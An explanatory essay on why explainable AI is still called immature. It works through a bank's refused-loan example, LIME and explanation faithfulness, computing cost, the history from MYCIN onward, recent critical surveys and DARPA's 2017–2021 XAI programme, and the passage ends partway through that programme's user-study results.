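# Why explainable AI is still described as in its infancy: interdisciplinary work, scalability and computing cost

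## What explainable AI is and how old it is

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for making an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people. It is needed because developers now build most AI systems by training a model on past data instead of writing the decision rules by hand. Training sets thousands or billions of numerical weights that not even the developers can read as reasons. Researchers call such a model a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Researchers who survey XAI still call it immature, and the reasons they give include too little cooperation between disciplines and methods that need too much computing on large models.

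### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank feeds her income, her debts, the amount she wants and a few dozen other facts into a neural network, a model built from layers of simple arithmetic units. Each of those facts is an input feature. The network returns a score below the bank's cut-off, so the bank turns her down.

Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know why, and probably also what she could do about it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) takes its examples of explanations from credit scoring. One that would suit her well is that she would have got the loan with $200 more income.

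The bank's model developer cares less about this one refusal than about whether the network has learned to rely on something irrelevant. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a medical case in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome the model had to predict. A model that relies on such a number looks excellent in testing and fails on new patients. At the bank, an application number might happen to separate good borrowers from bad ones in the old files. To catch this, the developer needs sufficiently detailed explanations of many decisions.

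The regulator wants to know whether the bank's decisions are lawful. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that tells a rejected applicant about her income, her job tenure and the size of the loan, but deliberately withholds the fact that it would have approved the same application from a man. Everything the bank told her is true, but the regulator also needs the fact it withheld.

No single explanation serves all three people. A list of a hundred scored input features may help the developer but will overwhelm the applicant. Telling her the exact income threshold helps her but exposes a rule that the bank regards as proprietary. Martens and colleagues conclude that "a good explanation" is ill-defined until somebody specifies the recipient, the purpose and the setting. They also distinguish "why did the system deny me credit?" from "why am I not creditworthy?", which applicants easily confuse.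 Explaining the model answers only the first question, because the network may rely on a proxy that predicts default well but does not cause it.

### The main kinds of explanation

The bank could have avoided part of the problem by using an interpretable model, one simple or structured enough that people can follow its decision logic directly. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) gives linear regression and decision trees as typical examples. A small decision tree serves as its own explanation, because the loan officer can read down its branches (income under $3,000, existing debt above some limit, refuse). Holzinger and colleagues repeat the common assumption that such models must be less accurate, but they also report a counterexample. Additive models, which sum a separate curve for each input feature and for some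 pairs of features, handled data from hundreds of thousands of patients with accuracy comparable to the best opaque methods.

Having chosen a neural network, the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, that is, an explanation produced after training for a model that was not built to be readable. Usually this means a second algorithm that studies the first. The main kinds of explanation are these:

- Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in an output: her income pulled the result down by so much, her repayment record pushed it up.
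- A counterfactual is a hypothetical input that would have led to a different output, such as the same application with $200 more income.
- Training-data attribution traces an output to the past cases that did most to shape it, perhaps a group of earlier borrowers with similar debts who defaulted.
- Analysis of internals looks inside a neural network for learned features, patterns that stand for something (a place, a topic, possibly financial distress), and for the way they combine into an output.
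- A self-explanation is a language model's own written account of why it gave an output, which the bank could request if it used a chatbot to assess applications.

The vocabulary for these methods is unsettled. IEEE's overview *Explainable AI* treats interpretability as the stronger property because it means that one can inspect the mechanism directly, while explainability requires only an account of why the system produced a particular output. Many researchers use the two words interchangeably, which Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) complain about in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*.

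Feature attribution is easiest to grasp from a worked case, and the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), is a good one because it never looks inside the model. Take a program that sorts documents by topic. LIME treats one document as a set of words, each present or absent, and makes several thousand variants by deleting words at random. It runs the model on every variant and records the outputs. Then it fits a simple weighted sum of words to those outputs, counting variants close to the original more heavily and letting only a few words have any weight at all. Those few weights are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

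ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the case to explain, f is the model, G is a family of simple models and g is one member of it. The function πₓ measures how close a variant is to x. L is the sum of the squared differences between f and g over all the variants, weighted by that closeness. A longer formula can lower L, but the applicant has to read it, so Ω penalises complexity.

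### Convincing and unfaithful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. LIME's L measures how unfaithful an explanation is, but only near the one case being explained.

In an example from Martens and colleagues, the bank's letter gives "employment stability" as the reason for refusing the loan, but the model doesn't use employment stability at all. The reason sounds right because human loan officers do care about steady jobs, and the applicant changed employer last spring. So she stays in her job for a year and applies again, but she is refused again because her income hasn't changed. She couldn't have known from the letter that the reason was false. Someone with access to the network could have found out in a minute by changing her job history, running the application again and seeing that the score stayed the same.

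A faithful explanation can also sound implausible. If the network relies on the application number, a faithful explanation will list that number and look absurd. The explanation is still good, because it shows the flaw in the model that the developer was hoping to find. How plausible an explanation sounds is therefore poor evidence of how faithful it is.

LIME's explanations cannot be completely faithful to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that only a complete description of the model could be, so they aim for faithfulness near the case being explained. Even that can fail. If the model's behaviour is strongly non-linear near the case, no weighted sum will fit it. Some behaviour also cannot be expressed in the chosen vocabulary. Image patches, for example, cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME can, however, estimate how well its explanation fits the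 variants it has generated and report this to the user. Afroogh and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion. They argue that if a second model were fully faithful to the first and people could understand it, the first would no longer be a black box and would need no XAI. They conclude that a post-hoc explanation of a real black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The logic is hard to fault, but it proves less than it seems to, because a road map is unfaithful in the same sense and still useful. The applicant needs an explanation that is right about her income, and researchers can test whether a given method provides one.

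### Computing cost and scalability

Computing cost is the processing, memory, time or money needed to produce an explanation. Scalability is how that cost and the explanation's quality change as the model, the input or the number of explanations grows. The two are easy to confuse because a method that scales badly eventually has a high computing cost, but a low cost on a small model is little evidence of a low cost on a large one.

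LIME's running time depends mainly on how many variants it generates and how long the model takes to process each. Using 5,000 variants on a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees (1,000 in this case), in under 3 seconds. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image-recognition network, took around 10 minutes. If a bank received 10,000 applications a day, one machine would need a little over eight hours to explain a day's decisions at 3 seconds each, but 69 days at 10 minutes each. This isn't a forecast, since the figures date from 2016 and compare different kinds of input, and a bank with enough money can buy more machines. But the method was the same in both cases, and the change of model made explanations a serious expense.

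The quality of explanations can also suffer, and faster hardware does not fix this. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of input features each contribute noticeably to a prediction, no user will understand the result, even if every weight is shown.

### From MYCIN to 2016

Explanation research is much older than the use of neural networks in lending. Its best-known early product is MYCIN, a program Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, which means it applied if-then rules that its builders drew from medical specialists.

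MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. In a retrospective chapter of 1984, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's developers recall that Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command so that he could see which rule had prompted the program's current question. The command printed the rule in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings, the group realised that an English version would partly justify the question to a physician, so they built a translator. The first journal article on MYCIN, in 1973, already included examples. Over the next two years, Randy Davis replaced RULE with WHY, which a user could repeat to climb the chain of reasoning to the program's overall goal, and added HOW, which led down the branches. A later survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system.

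These reasoning traces were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the program displayed the rules it had applied, but they still disappointed people. MYCIN did not store the reasons why its rules were true, which made it a weak teaching tool. It also could not follow a dialogue, so users had to spell out every question in full, and a simple question could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew. Preece (2018), in *Asking ‘Why’ in AI*, adds that the traces covered only the rules, so users could not see how the program code drew up the lists of drugs. More than forty years ago, the developers' chapter was already calling for interdisciplinary work, describing explanation as a challenge for computer science, education, psychology, linguistics and philosophy, as well as for the fields where people would use the systems.

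Research on explanation then dwindled, though historians of the field disagree about when. Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021), in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, write that interest subsided after the mid-1980s, along with interest in expert systems. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, describe an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. A literature review, *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations* (2020), finds that research stagnated in the 1990s and attributes this to the declining role of knowledge-based systems. It adds that in the 2000s, researchers on recommender systems concentrated on getting the recommendation right and less on explaining it. On all three accounts, explanation research shrank because the systems it served became less popular, and nobody claims that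 the work was complete. "Winter" is perhaps a little strong, since Mueller and colleagues themselves list work from those years on probabilistic systems and tutoring programs, and other researchers spent the 1990s trying to understand neural networks.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues presented LIME at a conference, and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, issued a call for proposals that later grew into a four-year programme. The call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), appeared on 10 August, three days before the conference opened, and already cited the LIME paper as an example of what the agency wanted. It attributed the problem partly to AI's success, because the learned models that performed better also explained less than the logical systems they replaced. Those older systems could produce a trace of their reasoning but had proved too expensive to build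 and too brittle for the real world.

The third was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted that year. It entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which many read as a right to an explanation, but how much had to be explained remained unsettled for years. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in the case of an Austrian who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit rating. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The rating company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied but does not have to hand over its algorithm, as the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF notes in *The credit scoring company must not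 disclose its algorithm*. An authority or court can examine trade secrets and weigh the interests on each side. An applicant who received the "employment stability" letter would have a strong complaint under that standard.

### Ten years old or fifty

Explainable AI is about ten years old if counted from 2016, or 53 if counted from the 1973 article on MYCIN. Afroogh and colleagues use the later date, writing that XAI became a formal research enterprise through DARPA's programme, and IEEE's overview also describes the field as taking its current shape after 2016. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), writing for the French data protection regulator's research lab, refer in *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning* to more than ten years of research, which puts the start slightly before 2016. This is reasonable because researchers were already publishing pictures of what image networks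 respond to by 2014.

The shorter count of the field's age suits the technical problem. MYCIN's builders only had to translate rules that people had written, whereas a neural network contains no such rules, and substantial funding for explaining one arrived around 2016. The longer count suits the problem of explaining anything to a particular person with particular knowledge and purposes. Mueller and colleagues expected the new generation of systems to relearn the lessons of the old, and thought it might struggle to match even the explanations that critics had found inadequate in the early 1980s. Being new is a reasonable excuse for not yet being able to read a network's weights, but a much weaker one for neglecting what the user knows and wants, a difficulty that MYCIN's developers had described by 1984 and Martens and colleagues still complained about in 2025.

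## What surveys say holds the field back, and the rival account

Researchers who review XAI usually have more specific complaints than that the field is young. Five reviews and position papers from 2021 to 2026 describe the field without using the word "infancy", and one even mentions maturity.

The oldest source is *Explainable AI (XAI)* by Saeed and Omlin (2021), a meta-survey, or review of other reviews, compiled from 58 papers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, by Longo, Brcic and colleagues, is a manifesto of open problems. It was posted in 2023 as a preprint, before peer review, and the 2024 journal version has a rewritten introduction and one more problem. In *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue that researchers built explanation methods before working out what the methods were for. Afroogh and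 colleagues (February 2026) go further and want the field to stop trying to explain black boxes to users.

| Source | Words for the state of the field | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Saeed and Omlin, 2021 | "no agreement on what an explanation is" | No shared definitions or measures; too little work with other disciplines; some methods costly with many cases or variables |
| Longo and colleagues, 2023 preprint | "many open problems require further exploration" | No standard way to evaluate explanations; ambiguous terms; disciplines working apart; models too large for existing methods |
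| Longo and colleagues, 2024 journal version | "the maturity reached in XAI research" | Researchers view open problems from narrow viewpoints; unclear link between explanations and trustworthy AI |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2026 | "we lack a clear empirical signal of progress" | Methods came before definitions and tests |
| Afroogh and colleagues, 2026 | "in a quandary or impasse" | Explanations cannot be both faithful and understandable; false assumptions about what makes people trust AI |

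The 2023 preprint uses a phrase close to "infancy", but only for one branch of the field. It describes explanations built from concepts that people recognise, such as the whiskers in a picture of a cat, as "still in early development". In the journal version, Longo and colleagues see signs of maturity in how XAI researchers now criticise their own field, in papers with titles like "Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!". This is weak evidence of maturity, because MYCIN's developers were already listing the faults of their own explanations in 1984.

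### Four things "infancy" can mean

A field can be immature because it is new, its concepts are unsettled, there is little evidence that its methods work, or few people use what it produces. Any of these can be true without the others.

Recent critics put the least weight on the field's youth as an explanation for its problems. Afroogh and colleagues count the years since DARPA's 2016 call against the field, because after nearly a decade its critics still see more problems than achievements.

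The field's concepts are unsettled, and this affects practical questions. Suppose the bank approves loans with a small decision tree, and one of its branches depends on the application number. Moshkovitz and colleagues would call the tree an interpretable model because a person can follow its logic. Afroogh and colleagues probably would not, because their glossary also requires an interpretable model to fit what specialists know about the subject, and no credit officer believes that application numbers cause defaults. Saeed and Omlin define interpretability as the degree to which an explanation makes sense given what its audience knows, so their answer would depend on the audience. They offered this definition to reduce the confusion but admit that it isn't ideal. In the journal version of the manifesto, Longo and colleagues avoid "interpretability" and "transparency" because other authors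 use both words in too many ways.

Evidence is scarce partly because researchers have no shared way to evaluate explanations. The 2023 manifesto notes that there is no gold standard for a good explanation and no clear way to compare results from different evaluations. Two research groups can therefore each test a method and report success without knowing which method is better.

Whether people use XAI is harder to judge. Longo and colleagues list applications to hospital records, credit scoring, forest inventories and teaching software. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply, in effect, that people often generate an explanation and then do nothing differently. Both can be right, because a researcher can apply an XAI method such as LIME to hospital records without any doctor changing a treatment as a result.

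Cooperation between disciplines would mostly help with concepts and evidence, since philosophers have long argued about what an explanation is and psychologists know how to run experiments on people. Computing cost mostly limits use, since a bank could have a well-defined, well-tested method and still find it too expensive to run on 10,000 applications a day.

### Where cooperation and cost stand in the reviews

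Saeed and Omlin asked which challenges and research directions the existing surveys of XAI report. They searched eight databases, with the final search on 16 February 2021, and kept only surveys that discussed challenges. From the reference lists they added eight papers that were not surveys, bringing the total to 58. They sorted the papers under 39 headings, 16 of them general and the rest tied to a stage in a model's life, from design to deployment.

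The largest heading, "Towards more formalism", has 23 papers and covers agreed definitions, general frameworks and rigorous measures of quality. Teamwork between people and machines is next with ten. Cooperation between disciplines and fitting explanations to the user's expertise have nine each. The headings closest to cost are time constraints, with two papers, and the economics of explanations, with one.

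Saeed and Omlin discuss scalability among the flaws of existing methods, not under its own heading, and base the discussion on a single paper. Their two examples are LIME, which has to fit a new simple model for every case it explains, and Shapley values, a form of feature attribution for which the computation needed can rise steeply with the number of input features.

These counts measure how often authors raise a problem, which is a poor guide to how serious it is. Survey authors read one another's work and can easily repeat a complaint about definitions. The search also ended before large language models had become the systems that most people wanted explained, so the low count for scalability in 2021 is weak evidence about 2026. The nine papers on cooperation recommend different things. Some call for psychologists to work out which explanations people can use, or for specialists in human-computer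 interaction to run more experiments with users. Another proposes using neuroscience to design networks that would be easier to explain, which would be interdisciplinary but wouldn't involve users.

Longo and colleagues, a group of 19 from philosophy, psychology, human-computer interaction, computer science and other fields, pooled the problems they saw instead of counting papers, and suggested solutions to each. They listed 27 problems in nine categories, which range from new types of AI and flaws in current methods to evaluation, terminology, the needs of different audiences, misuse and effects on society. The journal version keeps the nine categories but has 28 problems, adding the difficulty of explaining models that several parties train together without sharing their data. Neither list is ranked, and because the group's members study explanations, they could be expected to find many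 problems that need more research.

The manifesto lists cooperation between disciplines as a separate problem and gives two causes. Papers on XAI appear so fast that researchers can hardly keep up with their own discipline, let alone others, and disciplines use the same terms with different meanings. Longo and colleagues propose a common platform for sorting the literature, a glossary, joint workshops and grants for mixed teams. They also recommend cooperation for other problems on the list, including the shortage of user studies and the lack of criteria for showing that an explanation is wrong.

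The two reviews discuss computing cost and scalability only as part of other problems. Generative models have billions of weights, which strains existing explanation methods, and some feature attribution methods have to run the model many times to produce one explanation. Computing cost may still be a large obstacle even without its own heading, but neither review offers much support for ranking it near the top. The rival account starts from the most common complaint in the meta-survey, that the field has not defined or measured what it is trying to produce.

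### Methods before definitions

If XAI is merely young, then time, money and help from other disciplines should improve it. Moshkovitz and colleagues instead think its researchers worked in the wrong order, developing methods first and leaving the goals and tests for later, so their results don't combine into anything others can build on. Part of the evidence is a count of 617 conference papers, most of which propose new methods, while few define what an explanation should achieve.

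LIME is one of their examples, because whoever runs it has to choose πₓ, its measure of closeness. The applicant may get different reasons for her refusal depending on whether the bank chooses a narrow or a wide neighbourhood. The method doesn't settle which is right, because nobody has specified which aspect of an explanation the neighbourhood is supposed to control.

Tests of faithfulness have a similar problem. Some researchers alter the input and watch how the output changes. Others replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and check whether the explanation changes, or remove the input features that the explanation rates as important and retrain the model. An explanation method can pass one test and fail another, so two papers can reach opposite conclusions about it.

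Moshkovitz and colleagues add that even a faithful explanation can leave out what its reader needs. A heat map may correctly mark a lesion on a mammogram, but a radiologist who has already found the lesion wants to know what to do about it. Acting on an explanation also requires authority, and most methods don't specify who should change what. A developer can retrain a model, but a domain expert may want to forbid a certain kind of output and have no power to retrain anything.

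They therefore ask researchers to specify what they are explaining and to whom, and to make claims that an experiment could refute. They would also treat every automatic quality score as a hypothesis. For example, if a method scores well for stability, researchers should check that stable explanations help people with their task before relying on the score. They don't want researchers to pause developing methods, and they exempt research on model internals that aims only at scientific understanding.

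Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections. One is that existing methods are too poor a base for foundations, because many are broken or misleading, and that researchers would do better to discard them and try something new. They reply that the foundations they have in mind are goals and tests that future methods would have to meet, not necessarily theorems about today's methods. This seems right, and it removes most of the disagreement.

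Another objection is that new methods give practitioners useful results quickly, while foundational work can take years. The reply is that neglecting foundations is shortsighted and that good principles should lead to larger advances in the long run, but it includes no example of an advance in XAI that came about this way. MYCIN supports the objection, since its explanations grew out of a debugging command.

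The hardest objection to answer comes from the history of deep learning. Engineers found network designs that worked long before anybody had a theory of why, and XAI might find its foundations in the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues think this unlikely, because XAI has no signal of progress comparable to the rising accuracy that everyone could see on deep learning's shared benchmarks. They therefore expect further ad hoc methods to add to the confusion.

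The reply is good, but it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Image recognition researchers never agreed on a definition of seeing, but they had ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which anyone could compare two models. Moshkovitz and colleagues include among their open questions what the ImageNet of XAI would be. If the comparison holds, XAI needs an agreed test more urgently than an agreed definition. Such a test would be much harder to build than ImageNet, because whether an explanation is useful depends on who receives it.

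### What 34 researchers and practitioners reported

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked people who had worked with explanation methods to describe a recent project. Of the 43 who replied, nine had used only interpretable models, and the main results exclude them. Twenty-four of the other 34 worked in universities and six in industry.

The answers are consistent with a field that has many methods and little guidance. The 34 people named 40 different methods. Feature attribution was the most common kind, used by 24 people and accounting for 16 techniques. Eighteen people chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and ten because of the rigorous research behind it.

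They could tick several answers when asked what had gone wrong:

| Difficulty | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% | 15 |
| Had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 44.1% | 15 |
| Had trouble fitting the method into an existing workflow or system | 38.2% | 13 |
| Lacked computational resources or data | 29.4% | 10 |
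| Did not know how to set the method's parameters | 26.5% | 9 |
| Did not know which method to choose | 23.5% | 8 |
| Found no easy ready-made implementation | 11.8% | 4 |

Respondents could choose computing cost only in combination with data. Ten people chose this combined answer, but some may have lacked only data, so the number who struggled with computing cost could be anything from none to ten. Nobody in the group that used only interpretable models chose it, as one would expect, since they don't have to run a second algorithm to explain the first. The full results are in the appendix. The main discussion doesn't mention this answer, although it does mention the parameter problem, which nine people had.

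A difference of five people in a small group of volunteers is too small to show that computing cost matters less than quality checks. Only four of the 34 had analysed model internals, so the answers are little evidence of how much computing it takes to explain the largest models. The list of difficulties also did not include a lack of cooperation. Computer scientists who work without people who know the end users would probably have trouble explaining results to them, but this trouble could have other causes, including results that make no sense to anybody.

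About three quarters of the respondents nevertheless found the methods at least moderately helpful. Fifteen reported that the methods had helped significantly towards their goals, and 11 that they had helped moderately. One reported no help at all. At least seven of the 15 who did not know how to check an explanation's quality must therefore have found the methods at least moderately helpful.

That combination can make sense. A developer may use an explanation to find a bug, fix it and see the model improve, which shows that the explanation was useful without any formal check. But people can also feel helped by a false explanation. The most common check, used by 15 people, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. The bank's false letter about "employment stability" would easily pass that test. Four people had run a user study. Eight had not checked at all, and five of those assumed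 that the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to take part, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Everyone in the group had also used these methods, so the results can't show how many people never use them. Twenty-one respondents had meant the explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, like the bank's model developer, 17 for domain experts, and ten for non-experts, like the refused applicant. Three had wanted to comply with regulations.

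### The claim that post-hoc explanation is misconceived

Moshkovitz and colleagues believe that researchers can repair XAI. Afroogh and colleagues doubt it and fear that attempts at reform will make the confusion worse. Despite the broad title of their paper, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, they object specifically to post-hoc explanations of complex models when the purpose is to help users trust a system to the right degree or contest its decisions. They do not object to interpretable models, and they accept that explanation tools help developers debug.

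They list 13 problems, and the one that would do the most damage if it held is what they call the proxy model paradox. Call the black box M₁, and call the second model that explains it M₂. In LIME's case M₂ is the weighted sum. Let P be the set of all second models that fail to match M₁ completely and faithfully. A complete match has a sufficiently detailed counterpart for every mechanism in M₁. A faithful one goes through approximately the same internal process. The argument then has these steps:

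1. XAI explains M₁ by means of M₂.
2. M₂ either belongs to P or does not.
3. If M₂ does not belong to P, it makes M₁ understandable. M₁ is then no longer a black box, and nobody needs M₂. XAI has eliminated itself.
4. If M₂ does belong to P, the relation between M₂ and M₁ is itself opaque, so someone has to explain it with a third model, M₃.
5. If M₃ is complete and faithful, it makes the other two understandable and XAI again eliminates itself. If it isn't, the explanation requires M₄, then M₅, and so on without end.
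6. XAI therefore either makes itself unnecessary or never finishes.

Afroogh and colleagues compare this with Russell's paradox, in which the set of all sets that do not contain themselves contains itself if and only if it doesn't. Their argument has no such contradiction, because M₂ being in P never implies that M₂ is outside P. It is a dilemma between two outcomes that may be less unwelcome than they look.

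Under step 3, a successful explanation counts as a failure. If researchers found a complete and faithful account of the bank's network that people could follow, the network would stop being a black box because of their work, so it would be odd to call that work pointless. The account would also have to reach the people who need it. Afroogh and colleagues themselves define opacity relative to the person, so a network can be clear to its developer and still be a black box to the applicant.

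Step 4 is the weakest because an imperfect explanation needs a measure of its errors, not another explanation. LIME can measure its own fit by comparing its outputs with the model's. This requires no M₃, so the regress does not start. Afroogh and colleagues could answer that matching outputs do not prove a matching internal process. That is a real limit on LIME and calls for better tests of faithfulness, but it does not show that such tests are impossible.

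### Does a faithful explanation have to be as complex as the model?

The paradox rests on the idea that only a copy of the model could be truly faithful to it. A counterfactual is a good test of this idea. Suppose the bank's network takes 30 yes-or-no facts about each applicant. A table of its decisions on all possible applications would have 2³⁰ rows, a little over a billion. The statement "you would have got the loan if your income had been above the limit" concerns only two of those rows, the actual application and the same application with the income fact changed. Anyone with access to the network can run both. If the network approves the second, the statement is true of the model, however many weights it has.

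Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can be perfectly faithful to a model's decision boundary, the line between approval and refusal, and still be useless, for instance because it would require the applicant to be younger. Even a short explanation can be perfectly faithful if it answers a narrow question.

Afroogh and colleagues could reply that the counterfactual is incomplete because it doesn't show how the network reached its decision. That is correct, but the applicant didn't ask for that, and they accept contesting a decision as one purpose of an explanation. They could also reply that the paradox doesn't apply to a counterfactual because it isn't a second model. That would save their argument but narrow it, since counterfactuals are one of the main kinds of post-hoc explanation.

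A simple, faithful explanation like the bank's short sentence can still take a lot of computing to find. The bank can check that a change is enough with one extra run of the network, but to show that it is the smallest such change, the bank has to rule out all the smaller ones. With 30 facts, there are 30 single changes, 435 pairs and over two million sets of seven. A clever search may avoid most of these runs, but this isn't guaranteed for an arbitrary network.

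Even a complete description of a model's behaviour can be shorter than its list of weights. If a network with a billion weights had learned only to refuse everyone below a certain income, one line would describe every decision it could make. That line would not describe the internal process, which Afroogh and colleagues also demand, and few useful networks are likely to be that simple. Their argument does hold against anyone who promises users a short account of everything a large network does, because such an account exists only if the network is much simpler than it looks.

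Their other paradox is that detailed explanations overwhelm users, while simple ones are incomplete or false. But an incomplete explanation can still be true. A rejection letter that correctly gives income as one reason and omits the others may be all the applicant needs to reapply, even if a regulator would need more.

Afroogh and colleagues are more convincing about particular methods than about logic. They cite an experiment in which researchers ran explanation methods on image networks whose weights had been randomised. Guided Backpropagation, a method that highlights parts of an image, produced much the same pictures as before. A method that produces the same pictures whether or not the network has learned anything cannot be explaining what the network learned. The experiment also shows that researchers can catch an unfaithful explanation without building an endless chain of further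 models.

They also describe suppressor variables, input features that have no statistical relation to the outcome but help the model by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose the bank's record of an applicant's income contains an error, so that x₁ = s + e, where s is her true income and e is the error. Another field records only the error, so x₂ = e. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers her true income. Feature attribution will correctly mark x₂ as important to the model, although x₂ by itself does not predict who repays. A credit officer could easily misread the score to mean that applicants with a high x₂ are bad risks.

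This is a real danger, but post-hoc methods do not cause it. The formula x₁ − x₂ is about as interpretable as a model can be, and a credit officer who read it directly could make the same mistake. The mistake is to treat a fact about the model as a fact about borrowers, and switching to interpretable models would not prevent it.

Instead of explanations, Afroogh and colleagues want domain experts to test AI systems and certify those that perform well. They compare this with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which patients have taken safely for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. The comparison suits a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system, but it suits the refused applicant less well. Good results across thousands of borrowers don't explain why the bank turned her down, and European law entitles her to an explanation she can use to challenge the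 decision. Testing and explaining also overlap more than the proposal implies. An inspector checking whether the bank discriminates against women could resubmit the applicant's file with the sex changed to male, and the result would be a counterfactual explanation of her refusal.

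## The DARPA programme, 2017 to 2021

Longo and colleagues want funders to give grants to interdisciplinary teams. DARPA had already tried this on a large scale. From May 2017 to 2021, it paid machine-learning researchers, interface designers and psychologists to work on explanations together and required them to test their systems on people. If too little cooperation between disciplines is holding XAI back, the programme should have produced better explanations or a reliable way to tell which explanations are better.

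### How DARPA organised the work

David Gunning managed the programme for DARPA, and David Aha worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's official evaluator. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) write that the work was for end users who have to act on an AI system's output and so need to know why the system produced it. They give two examples. One is an intelligence analyst whose software flags items in large amounts of video and text, often wrongly, and who must decide which to report. The other is an operator who sends out a drone and must decide which tasks to trust it with next time. These became the programme's two problem areas, data analytics and autonomy.

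Eleven teams developed systems, of which five worked only on analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both. Each team had to build a model and an interface to explain it, because DARPA expected breakthroughs to come from combining machine learning with research on how people use computers. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), worked on the psychology of explanation. It reviewed what philosophers and psychologists already knew, collected cases of people explaining complex systems to each other, and advised the developers and the evaluator. Mueller and colleagues' 2019 review came out of this work.

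The developers' systems had little in common. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual units in an image network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could list those parts as its evidence for recognising a bicycle. Charles River Analytics added and removed concepts to see how a network's output changed, built a causal model from the results and turned the model into a narrative for the user. The Palo Alto Research Center mapped a simulated drone's flight and divided the path into segments that the system could explain one at a time.

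### Testing explanations on people

For the first phase, the Naval Research Laboratory gave the teams a template for an experiment with four conditions. In three of them, people use the explainable system with all of its explanations, some of them, or none. In the fourth, the control, they use the best available system that cannot produce explanations.

The control is necessary because an explainable model may be less accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts get 70 of 100 cases right with the ordinary system, 66 with the explainable system when its explanations are off, and 74 when they are on. The explanations add eight correct answers, but switching systems adds only four, because analysts get four fewer right with the explainable system when its explanations are off. An experiment without the ordinary system as a control would overstate the benefit of switching.

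The template also separated five things that researchers easily confuse: whether an explanation meets criteria set in advance, whether the user finds it satisfying, whether the user understands the system well enough to predict what it will do, whether the user does the task better, and whether the user knows when to rely on the system. The bank's false letter about "employment stability" could satisfy the applicant but leave her unable to predict that the bank would refuse her again.

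None of the five measures concerns computing cost. In its call, DARPA said only that the evaluator might estimate the working hours and other resources each team needed to train its model. The programme is therefore a fair test of cooperation, but it provides little evidence on whether explanations require too much computation.

DARPA seems to have scaled back two parts of its original plan. Its call scheduled "comparative evaluations" for the last 30 months, in which the teams would try their systems on common problems. This would have come close to the shared test that Moshkovitz and colleagues say XAI lacks. By 2019, Gunning and Aha described the problems as selected by the developers and the evaluator, and no longer called them common.

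DARPA had also wanted the psychologists to deliver a computational model of explanation after two years, and to show each year that the model could predict how well the developers' explanations would work. In the 2019 schedule this had become a "theoretical model". Gunning and Aha present it as a diagram in which an explanation changes the user's mental model of the system, which in turn affects performance and trust. Such a diagram helps an evaluator decide what to measure, but it cannot be used to predict whether a heat map will work better than a list of examples, so each team still had to run an experiment to find out.

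### When explanations helped

Matt Turek, DARPA's programme manager, reported in the briefing *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) that the programme's user studies had involved 12,700 people by July 2021, more than 1,000 for each developer team. Of these, 10,800 worked through a study on their own, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A researcher guided the other 1,900, about 15%. Few people who do paid tasks online are intelligence analysts or drone operators, so most of the evidence probably concerns people unlike the users DARPA had in mind.

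Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that gave decisions alone. This was the most favourable finding for XAI but the least informative, since people can like an explanation without learning anything from it. He also reports that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The effort of understanding an explanation could also make people perform worse.

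If an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases, a user who always agrees with it also gets 90 right. Explanations can improve that score only in the ten cases where the system is wrong, and they lower it whenever they lead the user to reject a correct answer. Reporting only the average over all 100 cases can easily hide a large benefit in those ten. It can also hide harm if explanations help users with the system's errors but confuse them about its correct answers.

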